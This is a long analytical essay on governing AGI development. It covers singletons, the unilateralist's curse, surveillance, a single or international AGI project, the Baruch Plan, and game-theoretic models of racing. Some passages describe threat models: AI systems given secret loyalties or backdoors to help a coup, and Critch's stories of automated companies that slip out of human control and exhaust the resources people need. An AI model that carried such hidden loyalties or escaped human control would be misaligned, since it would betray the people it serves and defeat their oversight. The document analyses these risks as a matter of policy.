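Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as the remedy for the unilateralist's curse, rather than a singleton. Under this principle, each actor lowers its own chance of acting alone until the group no longer acts too often. An actor can do this without consulting the others, by requiring a stronger case before it goes ahead. In one version of their model, an actor should go ahead only if it estimates the value of acting at more than 0.54 when there are two actors, or more than 1 when there are four, instead of anything above zero. The actors could also hold a vote. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias without giving that person authority over anything else.

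Scientists have done something similar. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017, but the principles they signed did not suspend anyone's research.

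These remedies work best among actors who want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. A laboratory that hopes to profit from a race, or a state afraid of its rival, may defect even if it agrees with everyone else about the risks. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which five nations vote on whether to go ahead. Four promise to abide by the result, but the fifth intends to go ahead regardless. National laws do not solve this, since the country that views the initiative most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

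The same arithmetic can also work against treaties. If twenty states must all ratify, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, there is again a 64% chance that at least one refuses. Negotiators can let the treaty take effect without the holdouts, but these may be the very states that most want to go ahead. Bostrom also points out that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay an agreement for decades, while a danger may become obvious only shortly before the world needs protection from it.

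Even so, the capacity he says the world needs is narrower than a singleton's. An institution would have to be able to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate races to develop the most dangerous technologies. It would not need to make states cooperate on many other issues. If a well-enforced treaty between the main AI powers could do the part that concerns AI, the argument would support that treaty.

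A singleton would also leave some dangers in place. Bostrom describes a category of technologies whose severe risks are hidden, so even well-coordinated people would go ahead, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the costs. A superintelligent system with a flaw that nobody understood could be one of these. A singleton would have no rival to hurry it, which would help if it used the time to look for the flaw, but it might still build the system in good conscience.

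Deferring to the group also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has usually turned out well, and it quotes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history does not clearly support conformity. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought he should not leak them.

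Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better. They add that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse did some good by offsetting that deference. This is a reasonable defence of a rule for particular decisions, but a weaker defence of a singleton. Ellsberg could give his documents to newspapers that the government did not control, whereas under a bad singleton there might be no such newspaper anywhere.

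### Whether a good singleton is within reach

States go bad fairly often, and Bostrom lists several ways in which other states limit the damage. A country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, and some of its people may emigrate. Other countries may invade or intervene. Inventions from abroad eventually reach it, and its citizens can see that people elsewhere live better. None of this would work against a bad singleton, because there would be no other states outside it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself to reduce the hazard, though this would help only while the singleton stayed good.

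Creating a singleton could be as dangerous as living under one. Bostrom warns of the risks if one nation or group tried to create a singleton by force while its opponents still had significant power. A nuclear-armed state that expected to lose its independence for good might prefer to fight while it still could, so an attempt to end arms races could cause a war. He notes that in some situations, trying to prevent a singleton could also be costly and risky.

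His 2019 paper is blunter about the use of force. In theory, he writes, one superpower could deal with the dangers described by the vulnerable world hypothesis if it became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He describes this option without recommending it, but a government that could be coerced this way would be unlikely to care about the difference.

A singleton would also need a way to stay secure. If individuals could cause mass destruction, treaties between governments would not be enough, and each government would have to watch its population closely. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears cameras and microphones around the neck. Software monitors the feeds and passes anything suspicious to officers, who can send a drone or a police unit. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

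The same equipment would let a government find its opponents before they could organise. Tyrants have so far needed people to police the streets and run the economy, and those people can refuse. Bostrom observes in a footnote that AI police and robot workers could weaken this restraint. He had already written in 2005 that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might be stable for ever. Even if a decent government built such a system and kept it on standby, someone else might later turn it on, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

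His main safeguard is a system that operates only with the permission of several independent stakeholders and shows each official only the information they legitimately need. He also argues that a careful project started in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, if it pre-empted a worse project that people would otherwise start in a panic. Both points have some force in a world of several powers. But it is much harder to see how the stakeholders would stay independent under a singleton, which by definition can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

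A world of many powers can still form a singleton later if the case for it gets stronger, but a singleton might be permanent. This is a good reason to wait, unless a catastrophe is likely to come first. Someone who thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is probably true, and expects the dangerous technology soon, will accept a much higher risk of tyranny than someone who doubts either. Much of the disagreement about singletons probably comes from different estimates of how likely the hypothesis is to be true and how soon the technology will arrive.

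### Losing control slowly among many powers

Waiting has its own risks, even if nobody starts a war. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes some of them in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a set of stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In the main story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, and they produce so much so cheaply that nobody can make a legal case against them.

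Regulators struggle to understand what is happening. In one version, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or become insignificant. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims threaten human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. Eventually the machines use up resources such as farmland and drinking water, which people need but the machines don't.

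Critch retells the story with the steps in a different order, and it ends the same way. In these versions, software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves, whereas in the original the companies bypassed them. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Changing one company's behaviour would therefore achieve little. He thinks the most extreme version, in which factories that build more factories cover the Earth, may be more likely with many powers than with one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

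*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally why people might lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies and states serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. Workers have received around 60% of American GDP for over a century. States need taxes and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

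In this future, people might stay rich through investments or a basic income but still lose their say over what the economy is for. In a worse version, they could no longer afford land and energy because AI systems would outbid them. People would probably notice and object, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies gaining from automation would spend some of their new wealth on influencing politics and public opinion, and so gain more. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

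Critch's stories leave it unclear why the AI systems stop serving the companies' owners. If each system did what its shareholders wanted, one would expect it to grow food when they were running out. Perhaps the owners give up control themselves. A board might tell its AI chief executive to stop consulting it, because consultation slows the company down, while wishing that every other board would agree not to do the same. The failure would then be that the boards didn't reach an agreement. But AI systems good enough to run a company might also be good at finding such agreements, so it is far from certain that competition would lead all the way to extinction.

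*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects instead that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters because a long plateau would give laws and institutions time to adapt. A plateau would be less reassuring if AI could already do most jobs, since the pressure to replace people would continue.

A singleton could end the competition, but Critch recommends the more modest goal of reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for companies and states to deal with each other. The reasoning in *Gradual Disempowerment* also applies to a singleton. A world government with AI workers and AI soldiers would not need its citizens, and they would have no rival state to move to. Because no competitor would overtake it for being slow, it could keep people in charge, but only if it chose to.

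### A forecast without a recommendation

In his 2006 journal note, Bostrom forecast that a singleton was more likely than not to emerge. He thought that better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might make one easier to create. Support could grow gradually as coordination problems became more pressing, or suddenly after a catastrophe, as it did for the League of Nations and the United Nations after the world wars. A single agency might also get far enough ahead in AI to stop others from catching up. His forecast covers all these routes, though some would be welcome and others terrible.

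By 2019 he had concluded that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to favour stronger preventive policing and more effective global governance. He acknowledged that other considerations might outweigh this reason, but did not say whether they do. He suggested that anyone trying to protect civilisation might start with partial measures, such as closer monitoring of biological laboratories, while bearing in mind that these might not be enough.

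His 2025 proposal for an internationally owned AGI company is also a partial measure in this sense, since it leaves existing states in place. It is compatible with the old forecast, because someone can expect a singleton within a few centuries and still think it unwise to try to create one in the next few years, when nobody has shown how to make sure it would be good.

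## One project, a joint project or several

In a world of separate states, the American government could merge its country's AI companies into one project, several governments could build AGI together, or companies could go on competing. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider the first option, centralisation. They define it as leaving only one project that does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. The government could do this by merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. Hadshar and Davidson use "Western" to mean roughly "American" because they expect AGI to arrive too soon for developers outside the United States and China to matter.

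Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, but they also think nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

### Racing at home and racing with China

If several companies are trying to build AGI, each may neglect safety for fear that another will get there first. A single project would have no domestic rival, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would help as much as it seems. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies. Competition can also make companies more careful. A company may look for faults in a rival's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, or make a safer product because customers want one and can recognise it. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that one project would reduce racing at home, but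 maybe not by much.

The note's argument about customers has weakened since it was written. In a 2025 online discussion of the note, one reader pointed out that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and many people had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against relying on consumers, but doubted that a government project would do much better by default.

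How much the United States races with China depends in large part on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead can slow down later with less risk of being overtaken, and Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be particularly valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. Pooling American chips in one project might therefore reduce racing later by first speeding the project up and extending the lead.

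But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently than the United States could. It might also try harder to steal the American model, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. If pooling chips added six months to the American lead and a Chinese merger cut it by eight, the lead would end up two months shorter, and both sides would be moving faster. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project. And politicians who had promoted the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause, however long the American lead.

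Hadshar and Davidson think the overall effect is unclear but guess that the race with China would intensify. The guess depends on China having enough chips to respond. If China doesn't, the merger would lengthen the American lead as intended.

### Power and coups

Hadshar and Davidson treat concentration of power as the deciding factor. A single project would have more resources than any one of several competitors, and it would face no rival with both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also be closer to the government, if only because the President would no longer divide his attention among several companies.

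They worry in particular about a coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of the country, perhaps permanently. Such a group would want much better AI than that available to anyone who might resist it. Competing companies have to sell their most advanced systems to keep up, so other people can get something close to the best. A single project could keep its best system to itself. Its leaders could also give AI systems secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards the interests of the developers or some other small group. Such a system might subtly slant its advice, or contain a backdoor for the group to use. Secret loyalties are more likely to go undetected when fewer outside experts can examine the system.

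Having several projects doesn't rule this out. Fierce competition might give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty. One company might also pull so far ahead that nobody could resist it. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could make such a lead very unlikely, for example by requiring the leading company to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute.

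A single project could also have safeguards. Private companies might adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, and the law might forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring these rules once it had become very powerful. With no competitors to lose business to, it would sell access only as long as someone made it do so.

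The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for oversight. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and that Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt had died. Congress might well know as little about a secret AGI project, which makes the argument about coups the most convincing part of the case against a merger.

### Theft, accidents and delay

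A single project might be easier or harder to secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it sooner, before its defences were ready. It could grow large enough to be harder to guard, since a national project with 1,000 employees would have more people who might leak something than three laboratories with 100 each. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would probably help more against less capable thieves than against China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive.

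Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. One critic illustrates this with invented numbers, giving a spy a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. If there were three projects, the spy might have only a 33% chance against each, but the chance of getting into at least one would be 1 − 0.67^3, or about 70%. Each laboratory would have to cut its own risk to about 21% for the three to be as safe as the single project. Hadshar and Davidson answer that security only has to be good enough, and that the US government could probably protect between two and five projects to a high standard, though they admit that they aren't experts on this.

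The same critic worries more about accidents. Each attempt to build AGI carries some risk of producing a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, so more projects mean more chances of disaster. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this argument holds even if no laboratory misjudges its own risk. A single misaligned system might be enough to cause disaster if attacking humanity is easier than defending it.

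More projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment. Davidson argues that a single responsible laboratory could change everyone's behaviour by sharing a solution, or by producing good evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power. He would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. His critic doubts that companies would share such valuable secrets with their competitors.

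Davidson, one of the leading sceptics of a merger, thinks that for the next few years one good project is more likely to save the rest than one bad project is to ruin them, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. He later became more worried about racing, and wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

Another objection is that centralising would greatly slow AI down, and that this would be good. Proponents of this view cite nuclear fusion, where they say funding went to ever larger versions of one reactor design while other designs were neglected. Others reply that fusion had to wait for better magnets and computers anyway. The Manhattan Project was centralised and fast, but hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it. A merged AI project, by contrast, would replace a thriving industry, so it might be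 slow. Whether the delay would help depends largely on China, since an American slowdown gives nobody more time for safety if a Chinese project takes the lead.

Hadshar and Davidson don't think a merger is inevitable, even though training keeps getting more expensive. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. The government can also get involved through contracts and regulation. For instance, they suggest that several companies could be required to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. Their critic would say this is still centralisation, but the companies would keep their own experts and models, so the danger of a coup would be smaller.

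### The Baruch Plan

All of this concerns a project under one government. A joint project would spread control more widely, but governments would first have to agree to it. They came closest to a comparable agreement in 1946, over atomic energy.

That March, a committee under the American diplomat Dean Acheson proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run its dangerous atomic plants. The committee's consultants, led by David Lilienthal, did not think inspectors alone could enforce a ban on weapons. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes them as seeing "no prospect for security" in a system that relied on "inspection and similar police-like methods". If the authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, the existence of any national one would itself be a warning. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme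 depended on openness and Soviet cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations on 14 June. It called for swift penalties that the great powers could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that states first ban and destroy atomic weapons and settle the controls afterwards.

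Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would go first. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet consent, the plan was never adopted. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Stalin might have rejected any version of the plan. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* notes that the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda when the foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when they would benefit. That explanation is right but incomplete. The order of the concessions also mattered, because the Soviets would have had to give up their chance of a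 bomb first, in return for an American promise.

The plan's wide support is still remarkable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. They also point out that the world had already seen atomic bombs destroy cities, whereas a future technology may not demonstrate its danger before governments have to act. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. One failure is weak evidence for a general rule, but a monopoly on AI would also require the leading state to give up its lead and the state behind it to stop trying to catch up.

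### From a CERN for AI to a legal monopoly

People often propose a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. Hassabis means a single team that would take the final steps to AGI. Juijn and colleagues' 2024 proposal, which Bostrom cites, presents it as a way to give the European Union a say in AI. Bostrom considers one version for Western allies and another for the whole world. The label may be popular partly because it leaves open whether the project would add to existing laboratories or replace them. Governments would give up little besides money if it only added a shared laboratory, but they and companies would give up nearly everything they are competing for if it replaced the existing ones.

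The comparison with CERN also fails on secrecy. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, and stealing a discovery in particle physics gives nobody much of an advantage. An AGI project would have to protect its models from theft while employing people from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection. Bostrom also doubts that a CERN for AI could move as fast as a company, and he thinks no currently feasible version would be big enough to take a commanding lead.

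*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban any other training run above a set amount of compute. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations, which GPT-4, released earlier that year, had almost certainly exceeded. Companies that rent out computing power would block larger runs, since they already track how much their customers use. Members would check on one another, keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside the consortium or broke its rules.

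MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as those that already existed and try to make them provably safe. It would slowly build more capable ones only after it had succeeded. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for new breakthroughs. Its researchers would work in a closed facility, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. All members would share the benefits, starting with scientific and medical discoveries, but only a vetted group would take part in the most sensitive research.

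Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. Compute may become a poor guide to capability as training methods improve, so the threshold would have to fall over time. A single institution might make slower progress on safety than many groups with different ideas, so they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. Safety research could itself be dangerous, because if a method for getting the same capability from a smaller model leaked, it might make the largest models much stronger.

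Hausenloy and colleagues don't address whether any of this is politically possible or specify how members would vote. *Taking control* (2023) also gives MAGIC the task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offers draft treaty language for the ban. The main obstacle is that the leading AI companies would have to stop developing their most valuable products, and the United States would have to give up its lead. Poorer countries, which currently have little say over AI, have the most to gain because they would get a share of its benefits, but other countries' agreement matters more. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a few others might begin with national bans, but a government that feared China would hesitate to go first.

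### A coalition that Washington would lead

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) starts from what the United States might accept. It proposes giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and letting Washington make the rest. The model is Intelsat, a satellite consortium that the United States dominated at first, with other members gradually gaining power.

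Forethought proposes nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their place in the chip supply chain. Forethought leaves China out because it presumes that the United States would refuse to include it, and leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later.

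The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. To pass one, the United States would have to persuade five of its eight partners. It could still block any major decision, since the others could not reach two-thirds without it.

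The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Member countries would stop frontier training outside the project. Non-members that also stopped would receive shares, cheap access to restricted versions of the AI and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

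The smaller founders would have good reason to join, because they might otherwise have no say over AGI. The United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or to sell them to China. Forethought acknowledges that such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if leaders expected AI to improve explosively. It thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet. In that case the main attraction would be sharing costs, and Washington might not consider this worth giving up any control.

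The allies would also need protection against the United States. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war unless both agreed to end it. But Congress cut Britain off in 1946, Bostrom recalls, and Britain had to redevelop the technology at great expense. Forethought's design therefore gives every founder access to switches that can shut down the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

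Forethought published a case against a single Western project and then a tentative case for an international one. The positions are compatible, because the later proposal would divide control among countries that fear each other's dominance. But the worry about China applies to both. If a coalition trained much larger models and cut off trade with those who refused to join, Beijing could easily see it as an attempt to win the race. Forethought accepts that a project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China, but considers it less feasible. It still worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and does not currently plan to take the work further.

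### Shares instead of seats

Bostrom's open global investment model would require fewer changes. As in his AGI Corp example, AI companies would sell shares worldwide and stay under the law of their home country. Some shares might carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, with those carrying more votes reserved for founders or for citizens of countries that accepted common rules on responsible AI. A single foreign country might own up to 20% of a company.

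Bostrom argues that global share ownership would include more people than American nationalisation, which would shut out the 95.8% of humanity who live outside the United States. He puts an American national project at about 0.96 on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. He estimates global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small and the numbers are rough. He admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence either way.

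His legal argument is stronger. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and other countries then have no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue. This protection is imperfect, since presidents have frozen foreign assets in emergencies. It also covers ownership of a company, not use of its models. When the US government cut foreign nationals off from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a foreigner with shares in the company would have kept the shares but lost access to the models.

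Existing AI companies would probably like this model best, because they could keep their projects and raise money more widely. The American government would have to promise not to nationalise them or impose punitive taxes, and that promise would become harder to keep as the companies grew more powerful. China would have some reason to invest, but Bostrom does not expect shares alone to persuade it to abandon its own projects. One commenter thinks founders and early investors have made the world less safe, and objects that the model would legitimise their enormous gains. Bostrom replies that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, as long as they stopped well short of confiscation.

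| Design | Owner | Members | Voting | Monopoly | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International authority | UN member states | No veto over penalties | Yes, over dangerous atomic work | Inspection and penalties |
| CERN for AI | Member governments | Europe, Western allies or the world | One vote per state, if it copies CERN | Only if states add a ban | None of its own |
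| MAGIC, 2023 | Signatory states together | Open to all states | Unspecified | Yes, above a compute limit | Cloud providers, mutual checks, chip controls |
| Intelsat for AGI, 2026 | Governments and investors | Nine founders, others by invitation | 52% for the US, with supermajorities on major decisions | Yes, among members and cooperating states | Loss of trade, shutdown switches, divided weights |
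| Open global investment, 2025 | Shareholders | Investors worldwide | By class of share | Optional | Law of the host country |

### What several builders can offer

Having several builders has advantages besides making a coup harder. Competing companies have to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, so Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to leave the rest of the world with much weaker AI. One reader objected that people could wait a few more years for the benefits. Hadshar and Davidson replied that even a short period in which a few people had vastly better AI than everyone else could shape the future for a long time.

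Competition can stop one developer from dominating everyone, and Bostrom agrees that it would normally be good for consumers. But he notes that it also limits what a company can achieve by holding back. If one company refuses to sell something harmful, another may sell it instead, so one developer's caution may not protect everyone.

Another argument, made by Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, is that groups of differing AI models will make more important discoveries than a single superintelligent one. Hard problems have many solutions that look promising but lead nowhere, and a model trained in one way may get stuck where another would not. Their example is stomach ulcers, which most researchers blamed on excess acid for decades. An influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few dissenters kept pursuing the idea that bacteria were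 responsible, and it turned out to be right. Groups can also include both cautious and bold members, whereas a single researcher finds it hard to be both.

How much a group gains depends on how its members differ. Copies of one model can explore more options if they choose their words more randomly or play different roles, but they all share the gaps in that model's training. Singer and Garzino Demo expect models trained on different data or built on different basic designs to make mistakes that are less alike. Their evidence comes from mathematical models and the history of science rather than experiments with teams of AI systems, so it is hard to know how large the benefit would be.

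This supports having several kinds of model more than having several developers. A single project could build varied models, while five companies that train similar systems on similar data might add little variety. Still, a company that is behind has a reason to try something different, and the managers of a monopoly can shut down every approach but their own.

Leaving AGI to several builders also requires less of everyone than the other arrangements do. No company has to close, no government has to give up its own programme, and nobody has to sign an agreement first. This is probably a bigger reason the world has several builders than any of the arguments in their favour.

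## Why competitors race even when all would prefer caution

Several developers can work on AGI without an agreement, but each may then go faster than any of them would like. Hassabis could sincerely favour a pause by all the big AI companies while Google was speeding up, because someone can want everyone to slow down and still think it unwise to slow down alone.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a racer as a company or country whose main aim in developing frontier AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. A racer will resist rules that slow it down and try to slow its competitors. A company that works fast because its customers want better products is not racing in this sense, although outsiders may find it hard to tell the difference. The EA Forum's topic entry *ai race* adds that a race between governments, unlike one between companies, could directly make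 war between great powers more likely.

### Three games

Game theorists study what each player should do given what the others might do. Suppose two countries can each hold back or race. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one country, and its rival faces the same choices and values. The numbers for the first two games come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and those for the last are invented for illustration. Only the order of the numbers matters.

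| Game | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Worthless victory | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, a country scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the country scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both therefore race and end up with 2 each, though they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because even a country certain that its rival would hold back would do better by racing. Governments face this dilemma if they believe the winner will dominate the loser and will probably keep control of what it has built.

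The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag if they work together, but may each run off after a hare instead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls it a trust dilemma. A country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since holding back together is worth 5 to it and racing alone is worth 3. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too, since racing is then worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. Governments are in a stag hunt if they think a race is so dangerous that winning it would be worse than holding back together, but would still rather race than let a rival win unopposed.

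In the last game, whoever wins the race loses control of the system, so winning is worthless. Each side does better by holding back whatever its rival does, because a second racer only adds to the danger. A government that believed this would hold back without a treaty. It might still badly want one, because a rival that disagreed could race and ruin them both.

Two governments may also disagree about which game they are playing. If Beijing sees a stag hunt but Washington sees a prisoner's dilemma, Washington will race. If Beijing understands this, it will race too, although it would have held back if Washington had shared its view.

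### How a cautious leader ends up cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds AI first. Its safety level is the probability that it succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

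A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the next team by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake it only by going just below s − d, which gives the rival a payoff of about s − d. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore gains by cutting corners only if

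s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the rival to overtake it, so it chooses a safety level equal to the smaller of 1 and d/e, where d is its lead and e is the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4. At enmity of 0.2 or below, the leader chooses complete safety.

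The leader in this model would much prefer to take every precaution. But if it did, a rival with more to gain from gambling would win with even fewer precautions. Each team's choice makes sense given the others' choices, but all would be better off if they could agree to be careful.

If each team's capability is a random number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, the average gap between the top two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). At full enmity the leader's safety level equals that gap, so the chance of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

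One might expect teams to behave better if they knew more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that they often behave worse. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
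| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has no particular reason to gamble, because it can't tell whether it is far behind or narrowly ahead. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak. When every team's capability is public, the leader gambles if the next team is close. If the teams are less hostile to each other, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, because a leader that is well ahead knows it and can be more cautious.

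In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams had little idea of their own capability, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The leading companies now release models every few months and outsiders score them on the same tests, so they are probably closer to the bottom row. More openness between rivals could make the race worse, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. For example, inspectors who reveal that two countries are nearly level, without also enforcing a limit, could make both go faster.

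Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but it can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With capabilities spread from 0 to 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the better of two.

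These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions, and a team can make up for any shortage of capability by giving up the same amount of safety. If capabilities were spread from 0 to 2, so that cutting corners mattered less, the 67% risk of disaster for two fully informed enemies would fall to 42%. The contest also happens only once and ends when somebody builds AI, so the teams have no time to punish each other for cheating or to learn from a small accident.

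The limit on enmity matters most for the argument about countries. At e = 1, a team considers human extinction no worse than a rival's safe success. Most people, and probably most governments, would disagree if they thought about it calmly.

### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both states, and if it paused, there is none. A safe victory is worth 1, and the cost of a catastrophe, C, can be arbitrarily large. They chose 15% after looking at surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

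Take two equally capable states and assume that the loser gets nothing. In the version of the model where cutting corners helps most, a state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas then give one state these expected payoffs:

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
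| C = 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
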